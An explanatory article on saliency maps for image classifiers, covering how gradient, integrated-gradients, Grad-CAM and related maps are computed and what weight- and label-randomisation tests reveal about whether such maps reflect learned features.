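# Saliency maps as evidence of learned features in pretrained networks

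## How saliency maps are computed and what they might show

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an image-shaped array of scores for how much each pixel or region matters to a neural network's output. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the image. When a network labels a photograph "dog" and the highest scores fall on the dog, the map looks like an explanation of the label. Because maps from untrained networks can also highlight objects, the common inference from such a map that the network has learned to recognise dogs needs care.

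### Convolutional networks and their training

Researchers developed most of these maps for convolutional neural networks. Such a network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes it through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter is a block of weights, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them for a small filter on a colour image. At every position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. The grid of results is a feature map, one per filter. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, write the layer in roughly this form:

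$$A^k_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{h,w,u}\theta^k_{h,w,u}\; f_{i+h,\,j+w,\,u}\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the layer's input, $u$ runs over its channels (the three colours in the first layer, the previous layer's feature maps in later ones), and $\theta^k$ contains the weights of filter $k$. The same weights apply at every position, so if a pattern in the image moves two pixels to the right, the filter's response moves with it. Feature maps therefore keep the layout of the image.

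Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the feature maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. The network then combines the remaining values into one score per class, $S_c$, and the highest score gives the predicted label. A final softmax step can turn the scores into probabilities, but most saliency map methods use the scores. This is because the probability of "dog" rises both when the score for "dog" goes up and when the score for "cat" goes down, so a map of the probability would mix the two effects.

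Before training, programmers set a network's weights to random values, with a spread that depends on how many inputs each unit has. This is called random initialisation, and a network in this state is untrained. If the weights all started at zero, the units in a layer would always receive identical updates. Training runs labelled images through the network and adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation finds that direction by applying the chain rule backwards from the output. Most saliency methods also use backpropagation, but they hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the pixels or the feature maps.

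People with few images rarely train a network from random weights. Instead, they take a pretrained network, add a new final layer for their own classes, and train it on their images. The network has usually been pretrained on ImageNet, whose competition version has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. If the pretrained weights keep changing during the new training, the procedure is called fine-tuning; if they stay fixed, the pretrained part is called a frozen backbone. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook whose prose was largely written by an AI model, demonstrates this with 30 training images of cats and trucks. A network trained from scratch reached 63.6% test accuracy on average. With a backbone pretrained on aeroplanes and cars, accuracy was 69.5% when the backbone was frozen and 76.7% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used a learning rate about thirty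 times smaller for the pretrained weights than for the new layer, so that training on 30 images would not erase what the backbone had already learned.

### Seven kinds of map

Write $x$ for the image, $x_i$ for one of its pixel values and $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$.

The **gradient** map came first. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a score that is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of a weight tells you how important its pixel is. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives:

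$$M_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

They took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values. A high value marks a pixel where a tiny change would change the class score a lot. Dropping the sign removes the distinction between evidence for and against the class. This may matter little on ImageNet, where the sign can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a ball gives negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive gradients when it is white on a dark one.

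**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. In *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), Shrikumar and colleagues observed that this improves the maps a good deal, and interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. A pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the network does, so if black is zero, a black ball can never be highlighted. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a sharp edge in the photograph can also appear in the map when the gradient has no edge there.

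Both maps fail where the score has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ it rises from 0 to 1, but it is already flat at $x=2$, so the gradient there is 0 and the only input gets no credit for the change. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the real one:

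$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example this gives 1, the right amount. In general the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. The paper argues for the method from axioms like this one, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several different sets of axioms single out the same formula, though each fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. These proofs are of limited help in showing what a network has learned, because completeness also holds for a network with random weights.

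**SmoothGrad** is a way of averaging rather than a separate score. In an image classifier the derivative for a single pixel can swing sharply between two photographs that no person could tell apart. So one adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes a map $M$ for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

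Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. $M$ can be any of the gradient-based maps.

**Guided backpropagation**, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced, changes the backward pass itself. Suppose a ReLU received the value $z$ on the way forward, and the signal $g$ arrives at it on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation hands on $g$ if $z$ was positive and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation adds a condition:

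$$g_{\text{below}} = g \cdot \mathbf 1[z>0]\cdot \mathbf 1[g>0]$$

The backward pass drops negative signals at every ReLU. The resulting maps are crisp, but without those terms they are generally no longer the derivative of the class score or of any other easily named quantity.

The two remaining methods work from feature maps. **Class activation mapping** (CAM), from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applies to networks that end in a particular way: the network adds up each of the last feature maps $A^k$ over all positions, and the class score is a weighted sum of those totals with weights $w_k^c$. One can then swap the order of the two sums and read off the contribution of each position:

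$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

Many networks have extra layers between the last feature maps and the scores, and so have no such weights. **Grad-CAM** fills the gap with gradients. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the derivative of the score over the $Z$ positions of each feature map and use the average as the weight:

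$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In a CAM-style network, the derivative at every position of map $k$ is $w_k^c$, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM with negative values set to zero. Both maps are coarse, typically 14 × 14 cells, so they appear as soft blobs when software stretches them to the size of the photograph. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the stretched Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map and call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

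The methods differ in what goes into them, and the differences decide how each one behaves when the weights change.

| Map | Pixel values as a factor? | Internal activations? | Chosen class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Only which units are on | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Only which units are on | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, minus the baseline | Only which units are on, along the path | Yes |
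| SmoothGrad | As in the map it averages | As in the map it averages | As in the map it averages |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Only which units are on | In the formula; barely in practice |
| CAM | No | Yes, the last feature maps | Yes, through $w_k^c$ |
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes, the chosen layer's feature maps | Yes, through $\alpha_k^c$ |

The entry for guided backpropagation comes from Selvaraju and colleagues, who found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph were nearly identical. They also showed 43 online workers maps for images with exactly two labelled categories and asked which category each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM. Whether a map is class-specific therefore depends on how the method behaves in practice as well as on its formula. Adding up CAM's feature maps without the weights gives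 a map that does not depend on the class at all and shows only where internal activity is high.

### Two inputs, two rankings

The maps can differ even for a model with only two inputs. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightnesses of two pixels. For a dim pixel and a bright one, $x = (1, 4)$, the output is $-1$. At the baseline, where both inputs are zero, the output is 0.

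The gradient is $(3, -1)$, the two coefficients. SmoothGrad gives the same result because the slope is the same everywhere. Gradient times input gives $(1\cdot 3,\ 4\cdot(-1)) = (3, -4)$. Integrated gradients multiplies the constant slope by the input's difference from the baseline, which gives $(3, -4)$ again. These scores add up to $-1$, as completeness requires. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) has an extra factor of one half in its linear case, which is a mistake because the scores would then add up to $-0.5$. Guided backpropagation, CAM and Grad-CAM do not apply here because the model has no ReLUs and no feature maps.

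The gradient ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ by size, 3 to 1, while the other two methods rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, 4 to 3. Both rankings are correct because they measure different kinds of importance. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the gradient a local attribution, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in an input. They call the other kind global, which measures what each input adds relative to the baseline.

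The same model hints at a problem with gradient times input, which tends to favour the bright pixel even when the weights are random. Suppose we replace the weights 3 and $-1$ with two drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. The gradient now ranks $x_2$ first half the time, as expected by chance. Gradient times input ranks it first whenever $4|w_2| > |w_1|$, which happens in about 84% of draws, because the formula still includes the pixel's brightness.

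### How a focused map became a sign of good learning

Researchers have expected saliency maps to highlight objects since the first gradient maps. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that pixels with large gradients can be expected to "correspond to the object location in the image". To locate objects, they thresholded the map, extended the result to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and drew a box around it. Their method, which used no boxes in training, had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner. In the same year Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, recalls that the results were surprising because it had been far from clear that a dog classifier would depend on any small part of a photograph,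 yet the maps were legible and concentrated on the dog's face.

Zhou and colleagues' CAM boxes had an error of 37.1% on the 2014 version of the task, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes. Without a hand-made rule for picking boxes, the CAM error was 42.9%. They credited the network with "remarkable localization ability", which is a fair description of what the system can do. But they compared only trained networks, so the result doesn't show how much of the ability came from training and how much from the architecture and the map formula.

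In their work on Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues used saliency maps to compare networks. They chose images that both AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 labeled correctly, showed 54 online workers a map from each network, and asked which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. The ratings favored VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so people could pick the more accurate network from the maps. However, both networks were trained, and they differed in architecture as well as accuracy, so something other than better learning may have made the VGG-16 maps look better.

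Researchers also used the appearance of saliency maps to judge the methods that produced them. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with, so they judged maps partly by visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. This was reasonable in 2017, and they were open about it, but it makes the evidence partly circular. If researchers keep the methods that highlight objects, the remaining methods will tend to highlight objects, and such highlights in a new map are weaker evidence about the network.

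Teaching material presents the idea without the earlier hedges. PyImageSearch's *Grad-CAM*, a programming tutorial, says that if the network is not activating around the proper objects, it "hasn't properly learned the underlying patterns in our dataset" and is not ready for deployment. This claim covers only maps that miss the object. But the tutorial also recommends Grad-CAM for verifying that a network looks at the correct patterns, which encourages the natural inference that a map on the object means the network has learned properly. That does not follow from the claim, and the claim itself is doubtful, since background can be good evidence for a label.

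Saliency maps can still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses and saw maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles, which raised the suspicion that the model was relying on gender. The training images supported this suspicion, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Retraining with added images of female doctors and male nurses gave further evidence, raising accuracy on a balanced test set from 82% to 90%.

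### Three claims in one sentence

"The map shows learned features" can mean at least three things. People slide between them easily, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that **the map depends on the weights**, so replacing them changes it. An edge detector fails this condition because it has no weights to replace. The weight randomisation test checks the condition directly by comparing a method's maps before and after some or all of the trained weights are replaced with random numbers. Passing is necessary but easy. In the linear model above, the gradient equals the weights, so it passes perfectly. But it would change just as readily between two sets of random weights, so dependence on the weights doesn't show whether they came from training.

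A stronger claim is that **the map depends on what the network learned in training**. Training affects the map only through the weights, so this claim implies that the map depends on the weights, but not the reverse. To test it, Adebayo and colleagues designed the label randomisation test. They shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The memorising network does no better than guessing on new images, so a method that gives the same map for both networks cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels. The memorising network has still learned something, so a comparison with an untrained network is also necessary. It also matters which property of the map changed. A map can change in many details after training but highlight the object both before and after.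 Its focus on the object is then no evidence of learning, even though the map as a whole depends on training.

The strongest claim is that **the highlighted region contains the pattern the network uses**. Such a map is called faithful because it marks what the output depends on. An experiment in Birchfield's textbook shows how training can shape a map without making it faithful. A network learned to tell cats from cars on photographs where every car, and no cat, had a small white square in the top-left corner. Its test accuracy was 98% with the square present and 63% without it, so it relied on the square. On images with the square, Grad-CAM always peaked in that corner, but it never did so for a network trained without squares. On clean images without the square, the first network's map still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time. One could answer that an empty corner is itself evidence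 of a cat for this network. In that case the region does matter to the output, but a person looking at the heatmap would find no pattern there.

If a saliency method is faithful across many networks, its maps must depend on training. Two networks with different training can rely on different parts of the same photograph, and when they do, a faithful method must give a different map for each. A single accurate map doesn't establish this dependence, because any map can be right about one photograph by chance. An edge detector, for example, will often outline the object a good classifier relies on, without using the network at all.

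Neither randomisation test can establish faithfulness, because neither checks a highlighted region against the network's behaviour. That requires changing the region and measuring the effect on the output, as Zeiler and Fergus did by covering patches of the image. Comparing the map with a box that a person has drawn around the object is not enough, since the network may rely on something outside the box. However, Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a photograph with a patch missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop for that reason alone.

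## Comparing maps before and after the weights are randomised

Dependence on the weights is the easiest of the three claims to check. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied the weight randomisation test to most of the methods described above, and researchers who later studied the question have mostly repeated or disputed their experiment.

### Three ways to randomise a network

Complete randomisation resets every layer at once, which leaves an untrained network with the same architecture. Cascading randomisation resets the layers one after another, from the output layer down to the input, and produces a new map after each step. By the last step every layer has been reset, as in complete randomisation. In the third procedure, Adebayo and colleagues reset each layer in turn while keeping all the others trained.

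Cascading randomisation starts with the output layer, which makes the class scores meaningless even though every layer below keeps its learned weights. A map that explains the class score should therefore change at this first step. Randomising one layer while leaving the others intact shows how much the map depends on that layer. The cascade cannot show this for the lower layers, because every layer above them is already random by the time it reaches them.

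The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with its extreme values cut off. Weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

The largest network was Inception v3, whose top five guesses included the right class for 93.9% of ImageNet test images. It consists of blocks that each contain filters of several sizes. Adebayo and colleagues reset it block by block in 17 steps, including the variables of its batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations. They also trained two small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background, and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. One, a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, reached 99.2% test accuracy on MNIST. The other, a multilayer perceptron, reached 98.7%. Every unit in a perceptron layer connects to every unit in the next, with no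 sliding filters, so nothing in its maps can be a by-product of convolution.

### Four similarity scores

To compare the maps, Adebayo and colleagues used four scores, each equal to 1 for identical maps.

The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels in each map by score and correlate the two sets of ranks. The absolute version drops the signs before ranking, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it. The signed version keeps the signs, which puts those two pixels at opposite ends of the ranking. For example, if four pixels score 4, −3, 2 and −1 in one map and 4, 3, −2 and −1 in another, the absolute correlation is 1 and the signed correlation is 0.2.

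The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps within a sliding window, here 5 pixels wide. At each position, it combines how closely they agree in average level, contrast and pattern. The fourth score uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, tallies the directions in which the values rise within each cell, and correlates the two maps' tallies. HOG therefore depends much more on where the edges in a map run than on how high the values are.

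To calibrate the scores, the researchers compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise. All four scores were within 0.002 of zero. This gives a baseline of about zero for noise, but two maps of the same photograph have much more in common than a map and noise do, even when the maps come from unrelated networks.

### Which maps changed

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps both changed when the weights were randomised. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) go through the published images and observe that the SmoothGrad map ends up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. A map can therefore change a great deal and still follow the outlines in the photograph.

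Grad-CAM maps also changed, and Adebayo and colleagues count the method, along with the gradient, as passing. The rank correlations and the appearance of the maps support this, but on Inception v3 the SSIM for Grad-CAM stayed high throughout the cascading randomisation, level with the methods that failed.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, whichever layers were randomised. Mucsányi and colleagues see some added noise in the guided backpropagation maps, but the edges stay clear even as randomisation reaches the lowest layer. In the most worrying example, Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays and computed guided backpropagation maps before and after resetting all of its weights. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not tell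 from either one whether the network had learned anything about bones.

In the main example for integrated gradients and gradient times input, a photograph of a junco (a small songbird), the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks had been randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this resemblance to the original map, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. So the weights strongly affected whether a pixel counted for or against the class, but had much less effect on which pixels stood out.

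Randomising one layer at a time gave the same result. The maps from the two guided methods hardly changed, whichever layer was randomised, and those from the two methods that multiply by the input kept the structure of the image.

### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran the label randomisation test with the small networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They compared each network trained on the true labels with a copy that had memorised shuffled labels and performed at chance on new images.

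The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially between the two networks, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but on the network that had learned nothing general about digits, they still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0. The integrated gradients and gradient times input maps again changed mainly in sign, and the 0 was plainly visible. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a sound explanation.

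Those last two methods score every black pixel zero, so on MNIST their nonzero scores all fall on the digit, whatever the network has learned. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that this is a problem when combined with completeness, the axiom that the scores must add up to the output. The memorising network's output must also be divided among the pixels, and only the white ones can get a nonzero score. Adebayo and colleagues saw the effect on Fashion MNIST too, though it was strongest on MNIST.

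In the weight test, random weights differ from trained ones in size as well as in content, so a map could change simply because the values inside the network became much smaller. The label test addresses this problem by comparing two networks trained on the same images, one with the true labels and one with shuffled labels. A changed map is still hard to interpret, because two networks trained on the true labels from different random starts would also give somewhat different maps. Comparing two such networks would show how much change to expect from the starting weights alone.

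### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network, yet its output for their three example photographs looked strikingly like several of the maps. Guided backpropagation and its variants, which had hardly reacted to random weights, produced the closest matches by SSIM. The researchers also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. The two guided methods gave nearly the same maps as for the full photograph, which suggests that they depend mostly on edges. Even a single convolutional layer with random weights can produce edge-like maps.

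The comparison is mainly a warning about how people interpret saliency maps. Someone who knows the label is "junco" and sees a crisp outline of a junco will tend to read the outline as the reason for the label. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias. The edge detector is an extreme case, because its outline cannot explain anything a network did. The comparison also weakens the case for using visual coherence to choose between methods, because an edge detector would score well on it.

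Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describe the same difficulty in terms of two unknowns, whether the network is sound and whether the explanation method is sound. Judging a map by whether it looks plausible leads to the right conclusion in only one of the four possible combinations. An odd-looking map may result from a flaw in the network or the method, but either may also be flawed when the map looks sensible.

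### The dispute over signs

Earlier in 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that networks with random weights give explanations visually and quantitatively similar to those from trained ones. This was a harsher finding than the later split result for integrated gradients. They measured similarity by rank correlation alone, on 200 images per dataset, after taking absolute values. Even the plain gradient appeared remarkably stable in that paper. In the later and better-known paper, the gradient passes, so the blanket claim that saliency maps ignore the network fits the workshop paper better.

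Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to the workshop paper in *A Note about*. They argued that two choices in the analysis had made their method appear stable on MNIST.

One was counting the black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline scores all of those pixels zero for every network. Two maps of the same digit therefore agree on most of their pixels before either network has had any influence. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining absolute scores are unrelated. With ranks as fractions of the number of pixels, the zeros have an average rank of $p/2$ and the others $(1+p)/2$, a gap of one half. That gap contributes a variance of $p(1-p)/4$, which the two maps share. The spread among the non-zero pixels contributes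 $(1-p)^3/12$, which they do not. For a large image the rank correlation is then

$$\rho = \frac{p(1-p)/4}{p(1-p)/4 + (1-p)^3/12} = \frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}$$

The correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half the pixels were black. A score close to 1 on MNIST is therefore almost no evidence about the networks.

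When they left out the black pixels and averaged over 50 images, the absolute correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. They traced this plateau to the integrated gradients formula, which multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's own value. Randomising the weights makes the gradient effectively random but leaves the pixel value unchanged. Multiplying the image by each of two unrelated random vectors gave products with a correlation of 0.424, close to the plateau for the real maps.

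The other choice was to drop the signs of the scores. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0.0 even when the black pixels were included. Sundararajan and Taly also drew positive and negative scores separately. In the trained network's maps, whole strokes of a digit had the same sign, while in the randomised network's maps, positive and negative scores were mixed together. The sum of the scores also shrank towards zero, as completeness requires when the class score collapses. An ordinary heatmap doesn't show this because the software stretches every map to the same range of brightness.

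The reply shows that the scores of integrated gradients depend on the weights, and that anyone who takes their signs and sizes into account can tell a trained network from a random one. Adebayo and colleagues accepted this. Their later paper reports signed correlations alongside absolute ones and describes the result as a conflict between what people see and what the ranking shows. The reply covers only one method on one dataset, provides no evidence in favour of guided backpropagation, and explicitly states that it has not shown saliency maps to be trustworthy.

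The reply does not fully settle whether saliency maps are evidence of learned features. Someone who infers from a focused map that a network has learned to recognise an object relies on where the high values are, usually in a heatmap without signs. The plateau at 0.4 concerns the locations of those values. Part of the agreement between a trained and a random network's maps comes from the brightness of the pixels, and accounting for signs does not remove it. A signed correlation near zero is also easy to get. If one flipped a coin for the sign of each pixel in the image, the result would have a signed correlation of about zero with any other map, but it would still show the object.

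### The test repeated in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the cascade with a wider range of methods on three networks pretrained on ImageNet. Two of them, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, are convolutional. The third, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and passes information between them using a mechanism called attention. The paper compares maps from each pretrained network with maps from the same network at the end of the cascade, and reports their absolute rank correlation and HOG correlation, averaged over 565 photographs. It leaves out SSIM, which can stay misleadingly high in this kind of test.

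Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the network's inputs and outputs. They divide the photograph into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, blank out many combinations of segments, and fit a simple model of how each segment affects the output.

| Method | VGG-16: rank | VGG-16: HOG | ResNet-50: rank | ResNet-50: HOG | ViT-B/16: rank | ViT-B/16: HOG |
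|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 | – | – |
| LRP (ε rule) | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | constant map | constant map | 0.248 | 0.861 |
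| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | constant map | constant map | 0.131 | 0.867 |

In this experiment, "full randomisation" means that every convolutional and linear layer received new weights. ResNet-50 still kept the pretrained values of its batch normalisation layers, and ViT-B/16 kept those of its normalisation layers, its position and class embeddings, and the projections that determine which patches attend to which. Only VGG-16 was fully random, so its columns give the clearest comparison between pretrained and random weights.

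The 2018 pattern holds up well there. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps score close to zero on both measures, while integrated gradients maps still moderately resemble the originals. The gradient does worse on ResNet-50, at 0.148. Some of that may come from the normalisation layers that stayed trained and some from the architecture, but the experiment cannot separate the two. The comparison also omits guided backpropagation, the clearest failure of 2018, and reports no signed correlations, so it tests integrated gradients only with the kind of score its inventors objected to.

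LIME and KernelSHAP show how much a verdict can depend on the similarity score. On VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, their maps before and after randomisation had a HOG correlation of about 0.86, far above anything else in the table, but a rank correlation of at most 0.26. Both methods take their segments from the photograph, so randomising the network changes the value of each segment but not the borders between segments, and HOG responds to borders. On ResNet-50, the randomised network's output no longer depended on the segments, so both methods returned a flat map, which *Playing the Network Backward* scores as zero by convention.

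The target for the rank correlation is zero because the two maps should be unrelated, so a strongly negative value also misses it. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a rank correlation of −0.502. The randomised network's map tended to reverse the trained network's ranking, so the method did respond to the weights, but either map could still be used to predict the other.

The paper also measures the backward calculation, treating it as a set of routes from the class score through the units to the pixels, each with a probability. It compares two networks by the distance between their route distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. After cascading randomisation, the distance was about as large as between two independently randomised networks, even where the maps still resembled each other. The weights therefore strongly affected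 the calculation, but much of that effect disappeared when the routes were added up at each pixel. The measurement shows where the effect is lost but doesn't restore it to the map, which is all the user sees.

Two other recent papers vary the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) resets only the last three layers of VGG-16. All the convolutional layers stay trained, so a resemblance between the maps could just as easily come from learned filters as from the photograph. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a weather-forecasting network. It randomises the weights with five different seeds and compares the trained network's maps with the random networks' maps. As controls, it also compares the random networks' maps with each other and both kinds of map with the input. These controls are a clear improvement for a method that multiplies by the input, because two maps may resemble each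 other only because both resemble the input.

### What follows from a fail or a pass

Passing the test is a necessary condition for a map to be faithful. Mucsányi and colleagues consider and reject a stricter condition, that a map from an untrained network should contain no information at all. A linear classifier trained on the features of a random convolutional network reaches about 4% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%, so even an untrained network's features carry some information about the image that a map could faithfully show. The test can therefore require only that the map change noticeably as the trained weights are randomised.

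If a method's maps stay the same after weights are randomised, they do not depend on those weights and cannot be evidence of what the weights had learned, however well the maps fit the object. This test rules out guided backpropagation as evidence of learning in the networks that Adebayo and colleagues examined. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cautions against generalising from a failure to the method as a whole, since the result applies to a particular combination of method, network and task. With other images, the same method's maps might change when the weights are randomised.

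A pass supports much less, because a method can pass both randomisation tests and still be uninformative. In an extreme case, a method could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and output the resulting noise as the map. These maps would contain no information about the image, but the method would pass both tests because any change to the weights would produce an entirely new map.

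In practice, a method can do best on the randomisation test and worst at identifying the pixels that matter to the network. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the gradient's maps for ViT-B/16 before and after randomisation had the rank correlation closest to zero of all the methods, the best result on that test. The paper also replaced pixels with the image's mean colour, starting with those that each map scored highest, and recorded how far the class score fell. Over the first fifth of the removals, the class score averaged 8.08 when the gradient set the order, the weakest result of the eleven configurations in the main comparison for that network. It averaged 6.43 with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, which was the strongest result even though AttnLRP's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.124 with those of the randomised network. Images with blanked-out pixels are unusual, so these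 scores are not a pure measure of faithfulness.

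## Why maps from untrained networks can follow objects

If a saliency map still highlights the object after all the network's weights have been randomized, the highlighting must come from the photograph, the network's architecture or the formula for the map. In most photographs, the main object has sharp outlines, stands out from its background and sits near the middle, so a calculation that responds to any of these properties will often highlight the object without any training.

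### Edges from convolution and ReLU

Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network that shows the effect. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i,j}\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{h,w}\theta_{h,w}\,x_{i+h,\,j+w}\Big), \qquad h,w\in\{-1,0,1\}$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel feeds into nine filter positions and affects the output only through those that are on, so

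$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{h,w} a_{i-h,\,j-w}\,\theta_{h,w}$$

The photograph affects a pixel's gradient only through which of the nine units around the pixel are on. In an evenly lit area, all nine are on or all nine are off, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. It equals the sum of the nine weights if the units are on and zero if they are off. Near an edge, some units are on and others are off, so the gradient takes different values.

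A one-dimensional example shows this, using the signal 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, which continues as 5s to the left and 1s to the right, and the filter (−1, 2, −0.5).

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter response | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit | on | on | on | on | off | on | on | on |
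| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The response at position 5 is −1·5 + 2·1 − 0.5·1 = −3.5, so only the fifth unit is off. A pixel that feeds only active units has a gradient of −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. The three pixels that feed the fifth unit each lose one of those terms. Pixel 4 loses the −1, so its gradient rises to 1.5. Pixel 5 loses the 2, so its gradient falls to −1.5. Pixel 6 loses the −0.5, so its gradient rises to 1. The gradient is the same in the bright and dim halves and differs only around the step between them.

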